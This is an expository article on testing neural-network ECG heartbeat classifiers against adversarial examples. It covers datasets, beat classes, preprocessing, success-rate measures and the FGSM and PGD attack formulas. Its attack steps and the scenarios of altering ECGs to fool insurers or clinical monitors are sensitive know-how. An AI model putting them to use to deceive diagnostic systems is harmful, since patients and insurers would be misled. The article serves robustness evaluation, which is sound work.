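# Adversarial examples against neural-network ECG heartbeat classifiers

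## Heartbeat classifiers and adversarial examples

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages that the heart produces on the skin. Doctors use it to find irregular heartbeats, and researchers have trained neural networks to do some of this work. A beat classifier labels a single heartbeat cut from the recording, while a rhythm classifier gives one label to the whole recording. An adversarial example is a recording that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network mislabels it but a person would still read it correctly. Testing a network against such alterations requires knowing what the recording shows, what happens to it between the electrode and the label, and how much the person altering it knows about the network.

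### The trace

Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves on an ECG. The P wave, a low bump, appears when the atria (the upper chambers) activate. The QRS complex, a sharp spike lasting about a tenth of a second, follows as the ventricles activate and pump blood to the lungs and the body. The T wave, a broader hump, appears while the ventricles recover. The top of the spike, called the R-peak, is typically about one millivolt (mV) above the baseline, while the P wave reaches only 0.1 to 0.2 mV.

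The RR interval is the time from one R-peak to the next. It is 1 second at 60 beats per minute and 0.6 seconds at 100. Cardiologists call a rhythm below 60 beats per minute bradycardia and one above 100 tachycardia. Clifford, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* that software can find R-peaks even in a noisy signal, whereas methods that depend on the faint activity of the atria suffer badly from noise. Some diagnoses need both R-peaks and atrial activity. In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the P waves vanish and the RR intervals become irregular.

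Most work on single beats uses the recordings described in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005). Boston's Beth Israel Hospital collected these 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people between 1975 and 1979. Each has two channels, sampled 360 times per second with 11-bit resolution over a 10 mV range, so the smallest step is about 5 microvolts. Two cardiologists independently corrected the automatic labels of about 110,000 beats and then settled their disagreements. The collection remains a standard benchmark, and *ECG-LDC* (2026), which proposes a classifier for low-power hardware, still uses it.

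### Five classes of beat

The cardiologists used many more beat labels than most classifiers do. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation's standard, ANSI/AAMI EC57, groups them into five classes. The beat types below follow the mapping of MIT-BIH labels in *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018). The counts, which total 109,494, come from *High quality ECG dataset based on MIT-BIH recordings for improved heartbeats classification* (Benmessaoud, Medjani and colleagues, 2024).

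| Class | Beat types | Beats in MIT-BIH | What it means for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (normal) | Normal, bundle branch block, atrial and nodal escape | 90,631 | Often nothing, but the class is wider than "healthy": bundle branch block is a fault in the heart's wiring |
| S (supraventricular ectopic) | Premature beats from the atria or the atrioventricular node | 2,781 | Common and usually harmless; frequent ones can go with AF |
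| V (ventricular ectopic) | Premature ventricular contraction, ventricular escape | 7,236 | Single ones are common; frequent ones, or several in a row, can signal danger |
| F (fusion) | A ventricular and a normal beat at the same moment | 803 | Shows that a ventricular source is active, so it matters much as V does |
| Q (paced or unclassifiable) | Paced, fusion of paced and normal, unclassifiable | 8,043 | Mostly means that the patient has a pacemaker |

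The N class includes escape beats, which start outside the sinus node, the heart's natural pacemaker, when that node stops firing. *A Novel Feature Representation for Single-Channel Heartbeat Classification* (2019) uses the usual simplification that N beats start in the sinus node. Nearly all Q beats come from four recordings with paced beats, and a study that leaves those recordings out has only about 15 Q beats left, too few for testing.

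N makes up 83% of the beats and F less than 1%. A program that labeled every beat N would score 83% accuracy on the collection as it stands. Moody and Mark warn that these shares do not represent patients in general, because the collectors chose 25 of the 48 recordings for their uncommon arrhythmias.

### From electrode to label

*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) outlines how a monitoring system might use a beat classifier. A wearable sensor picks up the signal, software filters it and cuts it into beats, a network labels each beat, and the results go to a healthcare provider.

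The filter is a band-pass filter, which keeps one range of frequencies and discards the rest. It has to remove slow baseline drift (around 0.5 Hz) and power-supply hum (50–60 Hz). Movement artefacts are harder to remove because they lie between 1 and 10 Hz and software can mistake them for QRS complexes. The MIT-BIH signals went through a 0.1–100 Hz filter before digitisation, according to *Global ECG Classification by Self-Operational Neural Networks with Feature Injection* (2022).

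Kachuee and colleagues add no filter of their own. They take lead II, one of the standard electrode views, which suits beat detection because its QRS complex stands out, as *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) explains. They resample it from 360 to 125 samples per second, which leaves no room for frequencies above 62.5 Hz. Their recipe then runs as follows:

1. Split the signal into windows of 10 seconds.
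2. Rescale each window so that its values run from 0 to 1.
3. Find the local maxima and keep those above 0.9 as R-peaks.
4. Take the median RR interval in the window as the beat period, T.
5. From each R-peak, cut out a stretch of length 1.2T.
6. Fill the rest with zeros up to a fixed length.

The paper does not give that length, but it is 187 samples in the public files. *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification* (Ma and Liang, 2020) uses the same input size for a network on the same data. At 125 samples per second, 187 samples last 1.5 seconds. For a heart beating 75 times per minute, T is 0.8 seconds, or 100 samples, so the cut is 120 samples long and 67 zeros follow it.

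The rescaling depends on the highest and lowest points of each window, so one unit of the model's input has no fixed value in millivolts. No electrode measured the zeros at the end, but an attack on the finished input can change them too. Each extracted beat runs from one R-peak to a little past the next, so it contains the end of one heartbeat and the start of another.

Benmessaoud and colleagues object to that last feature, especially when two neighbouring beats have different labels. They instead centred each cut on the beat's own R-peak and trained the same type of network on both versions. The network recognised 87% of the fusion beats with their cuts and 73% with Kachuee's. Each figure is based on only about 160 test beats, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the cutting method alone changes what a network learns.

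The Kachuee network is a small convolutional network. It slides short filters along the signal, and each filter responds to a particular local shape. Every convolutional layer has 32 filters, each five samples (40 milliseconds) wide. The network has five residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers, a shortcut that adds the block's input back to its output, and a pooling step that shortens the signal. Fully connected layers then combine the results. Kachuee and colleagues count 13 layers with weights, while Ma and Liang count 30 layers, presumably because they include steps without weights.

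The network's last layer outputs five scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If a beat gets a logit of 4 for N, 2 for V and 0 for the other classes, the probabilities are 84% for N, 11% for V and under 2% for each of the rest, so the label is N. If the N logit falls by 1.1 and the V logit rises by the same amount, the label changes to V, with a probability of 51%. An attack on this beat has to cause this or a similar change in the logits by altering the 187 input values.

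### How far to trust the clean accuracy

Kachuee and colleagues report 93.4% accuracy on 4,079 beats held out of training, about 819 in each class. MIT-BIH has only 803 fusion beats in total, so some of the fusion beats in that test must be artificial variants. This fits their remark that they augmented the data to balance the classes.

Accuracies are also hard to compare when test sets differ in class balance. Benmessaoud and colleagues claim that their 99.2% improves on the 93.4% by about six points, but they tested on beats in their natural proportions, where most beats are class N. The plain average of their five per-class rates is 95.9%, which is only 2.5 points higher than the 93.4%.

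Test beats may come from the same patients as training beats. The public Kachuee files hold 109,446 beats (48 fewer than the full count, or one per recording), with 87,554 for training and 21,892 for testing. *ECG beat classification using machine learning and pre-trained convolutional neural networks* (2022) states that the test beats come from different individuals than the training beats, but Kachuee and colleagues do not claim this in their paper, so it is not safe to assume. *ECG-LDC* splits its beats at random, 70 to 30, so one patient's beats can fall on both sides. *Global ECG Classification by Self-Operational Neural Networks with Feature Injection* remarks that few studies test on unseen patients. Guaranteeing that the patients differ requires splitting the original recordings by person, keeping records 201 and 202 together because they come from the same subject.

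### Classifiers for whole recordings

Much of the work on adversarial ECGs concerns rhythm classifiers, which usually use data from the 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a public competition to detect AF. Owners of a hand-held AliveCor device recorded their own ECGs through an electrode in each hand. The public training set has 8,528 recordings of 9 to 61 seconds, sampled at 300 Hz with a bandwidth of 0.5–40 Hz. Clifford and colleagues report that the final labels are 5,076 Normal, 758 AF, 2,415 Other (any other abnormal rhythm) and 279 too noisy to classify. Some papers quote an earlier version of the labels, which had 771 AF recordings and 46 noisy ones.

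Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, trained a convolutional network on 90% of these recordings, and it reached 88% accuracy on the rest. Like Kachuee's network, it has 13 layers, but the two have little else in common. Its input is a 30-second recording of 9,000 samples, which contains dozens of RR intervals, while Kachuee's is a single beat of 187 samples. AF is visible in the longer recording but barely visible in a single beat. The five AAMI classes also have no label for AF. During AF, the MIT-BIH cardiologists could mark successive beats as normal and note the fibrillation separately, as a rhythm.

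Errors also have different consequences for rhythm and beat classifiers. If a rhythm classifier gives one wrong label, the whole recording is misread. A beat classifier labels each of the hundred thousand or so heartbeats in a day, so whether one wrong label changes a diagnosis depends on what the system does with all the others. A success rate per beat therefore can't be compared with a success rate per recording.

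### What makes an example adversarial

Han and colleagues use "adversarial example" to mean an input x with a small perturbation δ added, where the true label stays the same and the result still looks like a real input. The network receives x + δ in place of x.

The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that barely visible changes to an image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction, and that the same altered images often misled other networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that this happens because these networks are close to linear, so many tiny changes to the input that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change.

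Ma and Liang use the fact that a network of this kind behaves like a linear formula near a given beat x. Each logit equals w·x + b, where w is a list of 187 weights, one per sample. This list is the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, so each weight is the amount the logit rises when its sample rises by one unit. An attacker uses this gradient to adjust the signal while leaving the network's own weights fixed. Training instead adjusts those weights, using the gradient with respect to them. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

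If each sample can change by at most ε = 0.01, or 1% of the scaled range, the most effective perturbation adds 0.01 to every sample with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every sample with a negative weight. This raises the logit by 187 × 0.01 × m = 1.87m, where m is the average absolute weight. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, such noise would typically move the logit by 0.14m, about one-fourteenth as much.

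This is why a network can cope well with noise and still fail against an attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes with a small fraction of that strength reduced its accuracy to zero.

The definition relies on a stable human reading, which ECGs do not always have. For the 2017 challenge, eight experts relabelled the 1,129 recordings on which the best algorithms disagreed most, with at least three experts labelling each one. Their agreement was 0.245 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If specialists cannot agree on the original, it makes little sense to ask whether a perturbed copy has kept its label, so clean recordings with uncontroversial labels are better for testing.

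### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, such as N for a beat that is really V. Five classes give 20 combinations of true class and target class, which are not necessarily equally hard to attack because each depends on the gradient of the difference between its two logits. Some studies use both kinds of attack. Han and colleagues pushed AF recordings towards Normal, the error that could leave a patient untreated, but accepted any wrong label for the other three classes.

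The attacker's access to the model matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, they have only the model's outputs or a substitute model they trained. SPSA, one black-box method that Ma and Liang tried, estimates the gradient using only the outputs, from how they change when the input is changed at random. It is slow, since each estimate took 2,048 samples, and they ran it on only 162 beats per class.

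An attack through a substitute network depends on whether examples built against one network also mislead another. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues on digit classifiers, between 2% and 87% of transferred examples caused an error, depending on the pair of networks.

Ono and colleagues expect manufacturers to keep the weights of a clinical system secret. They think healthcare providers with inside information could mount a white-box attack, and that anyone else, including patients, could attempt a black-box attack because researchers train these classifiers on ECG collections that are free to download.

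## Choosing the classes, the size limit and the measure of success

In an attack on a five-class network, a tester can aim for any of 20 different errors and use any size of change. The same results can give a success rate of 60% or 80%, depending on the denominator. It is best to choose the classes, size limit and denominator before running the attack, because a tester who chooses them afterwards can pick the combination that gives the most alarming or most reassuring result.

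### Which errors to aim for

Changing V or S to N hides disease, and changing N to V or S falsely indicates it. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes the harm of both kinds of error for rhythm classifiers. A patient whose arrhythmia is classified as normal may miss the best time for treatment, while a patient whose normal rhythm is classified as an arrhythmia may get unnecessary consultations and treatment. Falsely indicating disease can also be profitable. In one of the paper's scenarios, a cardiologist alters ECGs to fool an insurer's checking system.

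Other pairs matter less. Misclassifying V as F does little harm, because both classes indicate a ventricular source. Misclassifying V as S is worse, because it moves the suspected origin of the beat from the ventricles to the atria, where extra beats are usually harmless.

An average over all pairs mixes these errors together. Chen and colleagues attacked a rhythm classifier for the 2017 challenge recordings, whose four labels give 12 pairs. For one version of their attack, the average success rate over the 12 pairs works out at 99.3%. Eight pairs reached 100%, but AF to Normal reached 97.2% and Other to Normal 95.0%. The attack failed about 31 times in 3,900 attempts, and 28 of those failures were attempts to get AF or Other classified as Normal, so the errors that hide disease were the hardest to produce.

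Ono and colleagues pooled their source classes. They trained one perturbation to make the classifier label any beat as S, which worked up to 65.4% of the time, and another to make it label any beat as V, which worked 56.2% of the time. Both rates depend on the mix of beats in the pool, so neither measures how often a normal beat was misclassified as ectopic. The two rates are also not comparable, because the V perturbation had an amplitude of 0.4 and the S perturbation only 0.1875.

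*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) weights the pairs with a cost matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each target class. Each entry is the harm of misclassifying that true class as that target class. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies the same idea to image classifiers and sets an entry to zero when an attacker has no significant reason to cause that error. Both papers use the matrix to prove guarantees, but it works equally well for counting successful attacks. The 2018 paper adds up the costs of all the errors and divides by the number of examples whose class carries a cost.

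Suppose we give the harm of misclassifying V as N a weight of 10 and that of misclassifying V as F a weight of 1. On network A, attacks can turn 30% of V beats into N and 90% into F. On network B, they can turn 90% into N and 30% into F. The average success rate is 60% for both networks, but the weighted harm per V beat is 10 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 3.9 for A and 9.3 for B. The weights are a medical judgement, and cardiologists may well disagree about them, so researchers should also report the success rate for each pair of classes so that readers can apply their own weights.

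### How large a change to allow

The perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one per sample, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Ma and Liang limit the L∞ norm to ε, as do Han and colleagues, so each sample can move up or down by as much as ε.

A perturbation that moves all 187 samples of a beat by 0.05 has an L∞ norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of 0.05 × √187, or about 0.68. Moving only one sample by 0.68 gives the same L2 norm, but on a signal that spans 1.5 mV it produces a spike of about 1 mV, as tall as a typical R-peak. An L∞ limit of 0.05 would rule out this spike, which an L2 limit of 0.68 would allow.

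The L2 norm also grows with the length of the signal. Changing every sample of a 9,000-sample recording by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 4.7. Comparing a beat with a whole recording therefore requires dividing each L2 norm by the square root of the number of samples, which gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change. Some papers leave out the square root when calculating the L2 norm. Chen and colleagues' "L2" distance, for example, is the squared norm.

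The size limit ε should also be given in microvolts (µV, thousandths of a millivolt), because cardiologists can't interpret it in the model's units. If the input runs from 0 to 1, the limit in microvolts is ε times the range of the original signal. For a signal that spans 1.5 mV, or 1,500 µV, ε = 0.05 is 75 µV, and a limit of 10 µV is ε = 10/1,500, or about 0.007.

For the beats that Kachuee and colleagues extract, the relevant range is that of the whole 10-second window. One tall ventricular beat or movement artefact can double that range, which also doubles the real size of ε for every other beat in the window.

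| ε (model units) | Window spanning 1.5 mV | Window spanning 3 mV | What the 1.5 mV figure amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 10 µV | 20 µV | About two of the smallest steps in the MIT-BIH recordings |
| 0.01 | 15 µV | 30 µV | About three steps |
| 0.05 | 75 µV | 150 µV | A little less than a low P wave |
| 0.1 | 150 µV | 300 µV | A typical P wave |
| 0.3 | 450 µV | 900 µV | Nearly half of a typical R-peak |

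Ma and Liang highlight their results at ε = 0.1, and they trained some of their networks on perturbations of up to 0.3. Changes of that size could add or erase a P wave, so the true label may no longer be correct. Han and colleagues give their limit as ε = 10 without a unit. If their samples are in microvolts, that is about a hundredth of a typical R-peak. Ma and Liang's 0.1 would be 150 µV in a 1.5 mV window, which is 15 times as large.

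Other networks take signals normalized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so one unit is one standard deviation of the original signal. If that standard deviation is 0.2 mV, ε = 0.05 is 10 µV, compared with 75 µV in the earlier example.

The tester also has to decide which input values the attack may change. The zeros that pad a Kachuee beat can fill more than a third of the input, and the attack should not change them because no signal from the body could. It should also keep every value between 0 and 1, the range that Kachuee's scaling allows.

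Networks with extra inputs need similar care. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpatient ECG Heartbeat Classification with an Adversarial Convolutional Neural Network*, give their network 128 samples of signal and two timing ratios, such as the latest RR interval divided by the recording's average. They repeat each ratio 128 times to match the signal's length. An attack on the entire input could give one beat 128 different values for the same ratio, which no ECG can produce. (The "adversarial" in their title refers to a training method that discourages the network from learning who the patient is. It has nothing to do with attacks.)

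A test can also do without a fixed budget. Chen and colleagues search for the smallest change that produces the target class. Nearly all of their searches succeed, so the success rate matters less than the size of the changes. Those sizes also give an estimate of the success rate at any budget in the same norm, which is the share of recordings for which the search found a change within that budget.

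### Success out of how many?

Suppose a test set contains 100 V beats and the network classifies 95 of them correctly. The tester attacks those 95, trying to make the network classify them as N. After the attack, the network classifies 60 as N, 15 as another wrong class and 20 still as V.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted success rate | 60 / 95 | 63% |
| Untargeted success rate | 75 / 95 | 79% |
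| Accuracy on V before the attack | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Accuracy on V after the attack | 20 / 100 | 20% |

The last row counts as errors the five beats that the network misread before the attack. Dividing by all 100 beats gives a targeted success rate of 60%. The rate is 65% if the network had already labelled those five beats N and the tester counts them as successes, although the attack did not cause those labels. Someone could also report 80%, because the network labelled 60 of the 75 new errors N.

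The untargeted success rate of 79% probably understates what an untargeted attack could do, because this attack pushed every beat towards N. An attack that accepted any wrong class could have pushed each beat towards whichever class was easiest to reach, and might have changed some of the 20 beats that stayed V.

Han and colleagues report that the attack changed the label of 74% of the recordings that the network had first classified correctly. Only the AF recordings, about 9% of the collection, had a fixed target, which was Normal. If AF made up a similar share of the correctly classified recordings, the overall rate could be 74% whether the attack turned all of the AF recordings into Normal or none of them. We can therefore infer almost nothing from this rate about how often the network classified AF as Normal after the attack.

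Leaving out recordings that the network already misreads is sensible, but researchers should also report how many they left out. Chen and colleagues' pool of correctly classified recordings has 447 with AF, while the public collection has 758, so the classifier was evidently missing about four in ten AF recordings before any attack. The 97% success rate for AF to Normal applies only to the AF recordings that the classifier had read correctly.

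Small classes make rates uncertain. With 95 beats, a rate of 63% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and more if many of the beats come from the same few patients. Copying beats does not reduce this uncertainty, because the copies add no information about the network. Ma and Liang enlarged the rarer classes in their test set until all five were about equal, but the public test file has only about 160 fusion beats, so each would have to appear more than a hundred times to match the N class.

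### When most beats are normal

V and S together make up about 9% of the MIT-BIH beats, so an attack could make the network label all of them N and lower overall accuracy by only about nine points. A network that started at 97% would still score about 88%.

For this reason, *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* gives priority to other measures that the AAMI standard recommends. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of true V beats that the network labels V. Precision (also called positive predictive value) is the share of beats labelled V that are V. The false positive rate is the share of non-V beats that the network labels V. Attacks that hide disease lower sensitivity for V and S, while attacks that make healthy beats look diseased lower precision and raise the false positive rate.

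Zhang and colleagues' network had a sensitivity of 92.5% and a precision of 94.3% for V, on a test set with 44,259 N beats and 3,221 V beats. If an attack made the network label 5% of the N beats as V, it would add about 2,200 false V beats. Overall accuracy would fall by less than five points, but precision for V would fall to about 55%, so nearly half of the ventricular alarms would be false.

Ma and Liang balanced their test set, which gives every class the same weight and makes overall accuracy equal to the average sensitivity of the five classes. But an accuracy of 80% could come from a network that misclassifies a fifth of every class, or from one that misclassifies every V beat and nothing else. Ma and Liang report only overall accuracy and average precision, so readers cannot tell these cases apart. Precision measured on a balanced set also overstates precision in real use, where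 N beats are far more common and produce more of the false alarms.

The most useful format is a pair of five-by-five tables, one from before the attack and one from after, with true classes in the rows and the network's labels in the columns. Readers can calculate all of these measures from them.

### Separate patients for training and testing

Heartbeats from one person resemble each other. If some of a patient's beats are in the training set and others are in the test set, the network can classify the test beats well by learning the quirks of that patient's heartbeats.

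Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepArrhythmia*, measured the effect by testing one type of convolutional network on two splits of the MIT-BIH data. The network recognised 90.0% of S beats and 87.5% of F beats when they divided the beats at random, but 9.7% and 0.5% when they divided them by patient.

This matters for an attack as well as for the clean accuracy, because it determines which beats there are to attack. The usual patient-wise test set has 1,837 S beats and 388 F beats. Li and colleagues' figures would leave about 180 S beats and two F beats that the network classifies correctly. Two beats are too few for a meaningful success rate, so the result to report for F is that the network cannot recognise the class. A random split would supply plenty of correctly classified beats, but the network's accuracy would partly depend on having been trained on the same patients, and it would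 not have been trained on a new patient in a clinic. Zhang and colleagues' patient-wise classifier does better, recognising 78.8% of S beats from the same test recordings, which would leave over 1,400 to attack.

The usual split comes from de Chazal and colleagues. It drops the paced recordings and divides the rest into a training set, DS1, and a test set, DS2, with 22 recordings each. Recordings 201 and 202 come from the same patient but are in different sets, so a careful tester removes one of them. Only seven Q beats are left for testing, so in practice there are four classes and 12 source–target pairs.

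Some attacks learn from data too, for example by training a substitute network or a single perturbation for many beats. Their training beats should also come from patients outside the test set. Otherwise the attack may rely on features of the patients it is tested on.

### Noise of the same size

If ordinary noise changes the labels as often as the attack does, the network is fragile, but the design of the perturbation has added nothing. A test therefore needs a control that replaces the perturbation with noise of equal size.

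As an easy control, the tester can flip the sign of each sample's change at random, or shuffle the changes into a random order, and add the result to the same beat. Either method preserves the perturbation's L∞ and L2 norms but destroys its match with the network's gradient. The tester then counts errors as before. If the noise makes the network classify 4 of the 95 V beats as N, the tester reports 60 errors from the attack against 4 from the noise. Averaging the counts over several random draws gives a steadier figure, but keeping only the most damaging draw for each beat would make the control a crude attack.

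Random noise of this kind is jagged, unlike most of the noise in a real ECG. A second control can use noise recorded from people, scaled to the same RMS size as the perturbation. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) added recorded baseline wander, electrode movement and motion artefact, separately and all together, to filtered ECGs from 2,678 people with AF, ST depression (a lowered stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave) or a normal ECG. They then turned each whole recording into an image and gave it to an image network that they had partly retrained for the task.

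They scaled the combined noise to a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 to 10 decibels, so the ECG had about three to ten times the power of the noise. For an ECG with an RMS size of 0.2 mV, the RMS size of the noise would be roughly 63 to 112 µV. A perturbation of 75 µV at every sample falls within that range, while one of 10 µV is much smaller.

Venton and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision into a number between 0 and 1. They drew the images either as scalograms, which show the frequencies in the signal, or as attractors, which show the shape of its waves.

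| Training data | Test data | Change in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | None (0.79 for scalograms, 0.70 for attractors) |
| Combined noise | Combined noise | Down to 0.77 for scalograms and 0.65 for attractors |
| Clean | Baseline wander | Down by less than 0.04 |
| Clean | Electrode movement, motion artefact or combined noise | Down by about 0.1 for scalograms and 0.2 for attractors |

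The network coped far better with noise when its training data had included some. An attack on a network trained only on clean ECGs may therefore reveal a weakness that any disturbance of the same size would expose. The comparison between types of noise is less certain, because Venton and colleagues calculated one scaling factor for the combined noise and applied it to each type alone, so the types may have differed in strength.

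The control for an attack on a beat classifier has to use the same network, the same beats and the same size of change as the attack. Their study cannot serve as this control because it used whole recordings and did not match the size of the noise to the size limit of any attack.

Han and colleagues also used random noise, but for a different purpose. They added it to examples that already fooled the network, and 87.6% of these still fooled it afterwards. This is evidence that small disturbances do not easily undo the attack. Because they did not add the same noise to the original recordings, we cannot tell how often the noise alone would have fooled the network. The 87.6% is a share of the recordings for which the attack had already succeeded. As a share of all the recordings that the network first classified correctly, it is about 65%.

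### Checklist for a published success rate

1. Does the rate count single beats or whole recordings?
2. Did the attack have to reach one chosen class, or did any error count?
3. Is there a separate rate for each source–target pair, especially V to N and N to V?
4. Which norm does the budget use, and how large is it in microvolts?
5. Could the attack change padding or other values that no electrode measured?
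6. Does the denominator include inputs that the network misread beforehand, and how many different inputs does it contain?
7. What were the sensitivity and precision for each class before and after the attack?
8. Did the training and test beats come from different patients?
9. How often did noise of the same size cause the same error?

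## Perturbations built by following the gradient

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute which way to move each sample of an ECG to make the label wrong. Two standard methods do this while keeping the change within a fixed limit ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Both come from image recognition, and on an ECG both leave jagged marks that a doctor can spot. Han and colleagues modified PGD to smooth out those marks, then tested the resulting ECGs on a rhythm classifier and showed them to two clinicians.

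### One large step

Training lowers a loss function, L, which measures how wrong the network's output is. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. If that probability is 84%, the loss is 0.17, and if it is 1%, the loss is 4.6. An attack changes the input to raise the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest way to do so:

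x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x is the beat, y is its true class, f(x) is the network's output, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a beat of 187 samples, the method works as follows:

1. Run the beat through the network and compute the loss for its true class.
2. Use backpropagation to get the gradient, which has one number per sample.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the gradient there is exactly zero).
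4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the beat.
5. Bring any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest end of it, and restore the padding.

For a linear score, using only the sign of each gradient value is the best choice, because an L∞ budget lets every sample move by the full ε. With 187 samples, a mean absolute weight of 0.2 and ε = 0.02, the score moves by 187 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.75, although the average sample contributes only 0.004.

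Whether a change of 0.75 is enough to change the label depends on the gap between the class logits. Suppose a beat has a logit of 4 for N and 2 for V. The attack raises the V logit minus the N logit, which starts at −2. If the weights of that difference average 0.2, ε = 0.02 raises it by 0.75, to −1.25, and the label stays N. Raising it to zero takes an ε of just over 0.053, which is 80 µV in a window spanning 1.5 mV.

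The movement grows with the number of samples, so a 9,000-sample recording with the same average weight would allow a movement of 36. But a network for long recordings may well have smaller weights per sample, so rhythm classifiers are not necessarily easier to fool than beat classifiers.

FGSM is exact only when the score is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it halfway through the step.

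### Aiming at one class

A targeted attack replaces the true class with the target class, t, and reverses the sign. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write it as:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), t))

In a targeted attack, the loss is low when the network gives the target class a high probability, so the attack has to lower the loss. A programmer who changes the class but forgets to change the sign of the step will push the beat away from the target class, and the near-zero success rate will make the network look robust.

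The two versions also weight the logits differently. The gradient of the untargeted loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the five logits, with weights that depend on the class probabilities. For the beat with logits of 4 and 2 (probabilities of 84% for N and 11% for V), the untargeted attack pushes the N logit down with a weight of 0.16, the V logit up with a weight of 0.11, and each of the others up with a weight of 0.015. It therefore tends to move the beat towards the second most likely class. An attack that targets F pushes the F logit up with a weight of 0.98 and the N logit down with a weight of 0.84.

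A tester who wants to know how often V becomes N should therefore target N. If F is the runner-up for most V beats, an untargeted attack will mostly produce F. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out that untargeted attacks on image classifiers can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. With only five heartbeat classes, a tester can run all 20 source–target pairs and doesn't need such a rule.

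### Many small steps

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. It repeats a small version of FGSM and, after each step, brings the result back within the budget:

xᵢ₊₁ = Clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵢ), y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The Clip function keeps each sample within ε of its original value and can also keep it within the permitted input range. A targeted attack again replaces the true class with the target class and the plus sign with a minus sign.

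Suppose a sample starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005. If the gradient is positive for five steps, the first four move the sample to 0.505, 0.510, 0.515 and 0.520. The fifth would take it to 0.525, so Clip returns it to 0.520. If the other samples' movements then make the gradient negative, the next step moves the sample back to 0.515. FGSM would have moved it to 0.520 in one step and left it there.

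The step size, α, and the number of steps, T, must be chosen together. If α = 0.0005 and T = 20, no sample can move by more than 0.01, so a test with a stated limit of ε = 0.02 uses only half the allowed range. If α is as large as 2ε, every step leaves each sample at one limit or the other, and the attack cannot reach the values in between. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step on a scale of 0 to 255. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16, four more than a pixel needs to reach the limit. They say they chose this rule by rough judgement to limit the amount of computation.

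Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) warn in *WITCHcraft* that iterative attacks from a single starting point are highly sensitive to the step size, so they draw it at random. For an ECG test, it is simpler to try several step sizes and keep adding steps until the attack's success rate stops rising.

In Kurakin and colleagues' large-scale study, extra steps made a targeted attack much stronger. Their undefended image network labelled 78% of clean images correctly. A single step towards the least likely class, with ε = 16, reduced this to 29.5%, and repeated steps reduced it to 0.7%. Repetition strengthened the attack far less when there was no target, leaving 25.9% of the images correctly labelled at the same ε. A low success rate with FGSM in a targeted test is therefore weak evidence that PGD would also fail.

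FGSM can also give misleading results when the network has trained on FGSM examples. Kurakin and colleagues found that such a network could be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they call label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to build the perturbation, and the change is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how researchers use PGD, similarly describes FGSM as quick to compute but prone to underestimating the worst case.

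### Random restarts

PGD follows the slope from wherever it starts, so it can end on a minor peak of the loss and miss a higher one nearby. To reduce this risk, the tester uses random restarts, running PGD from several random points within the budget and counting the attack on an input as successful if any run succeeds. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 20 steps from each of five starting points take 100 forward and 100 backward passes per beat.

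*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which established PGD as a standard test, examined whether the starting point matters by restarting PGD from many random points around images from two small collections. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but their losses plateaued within a few steps at similar values. The paper concluded that PGD is probably close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack.

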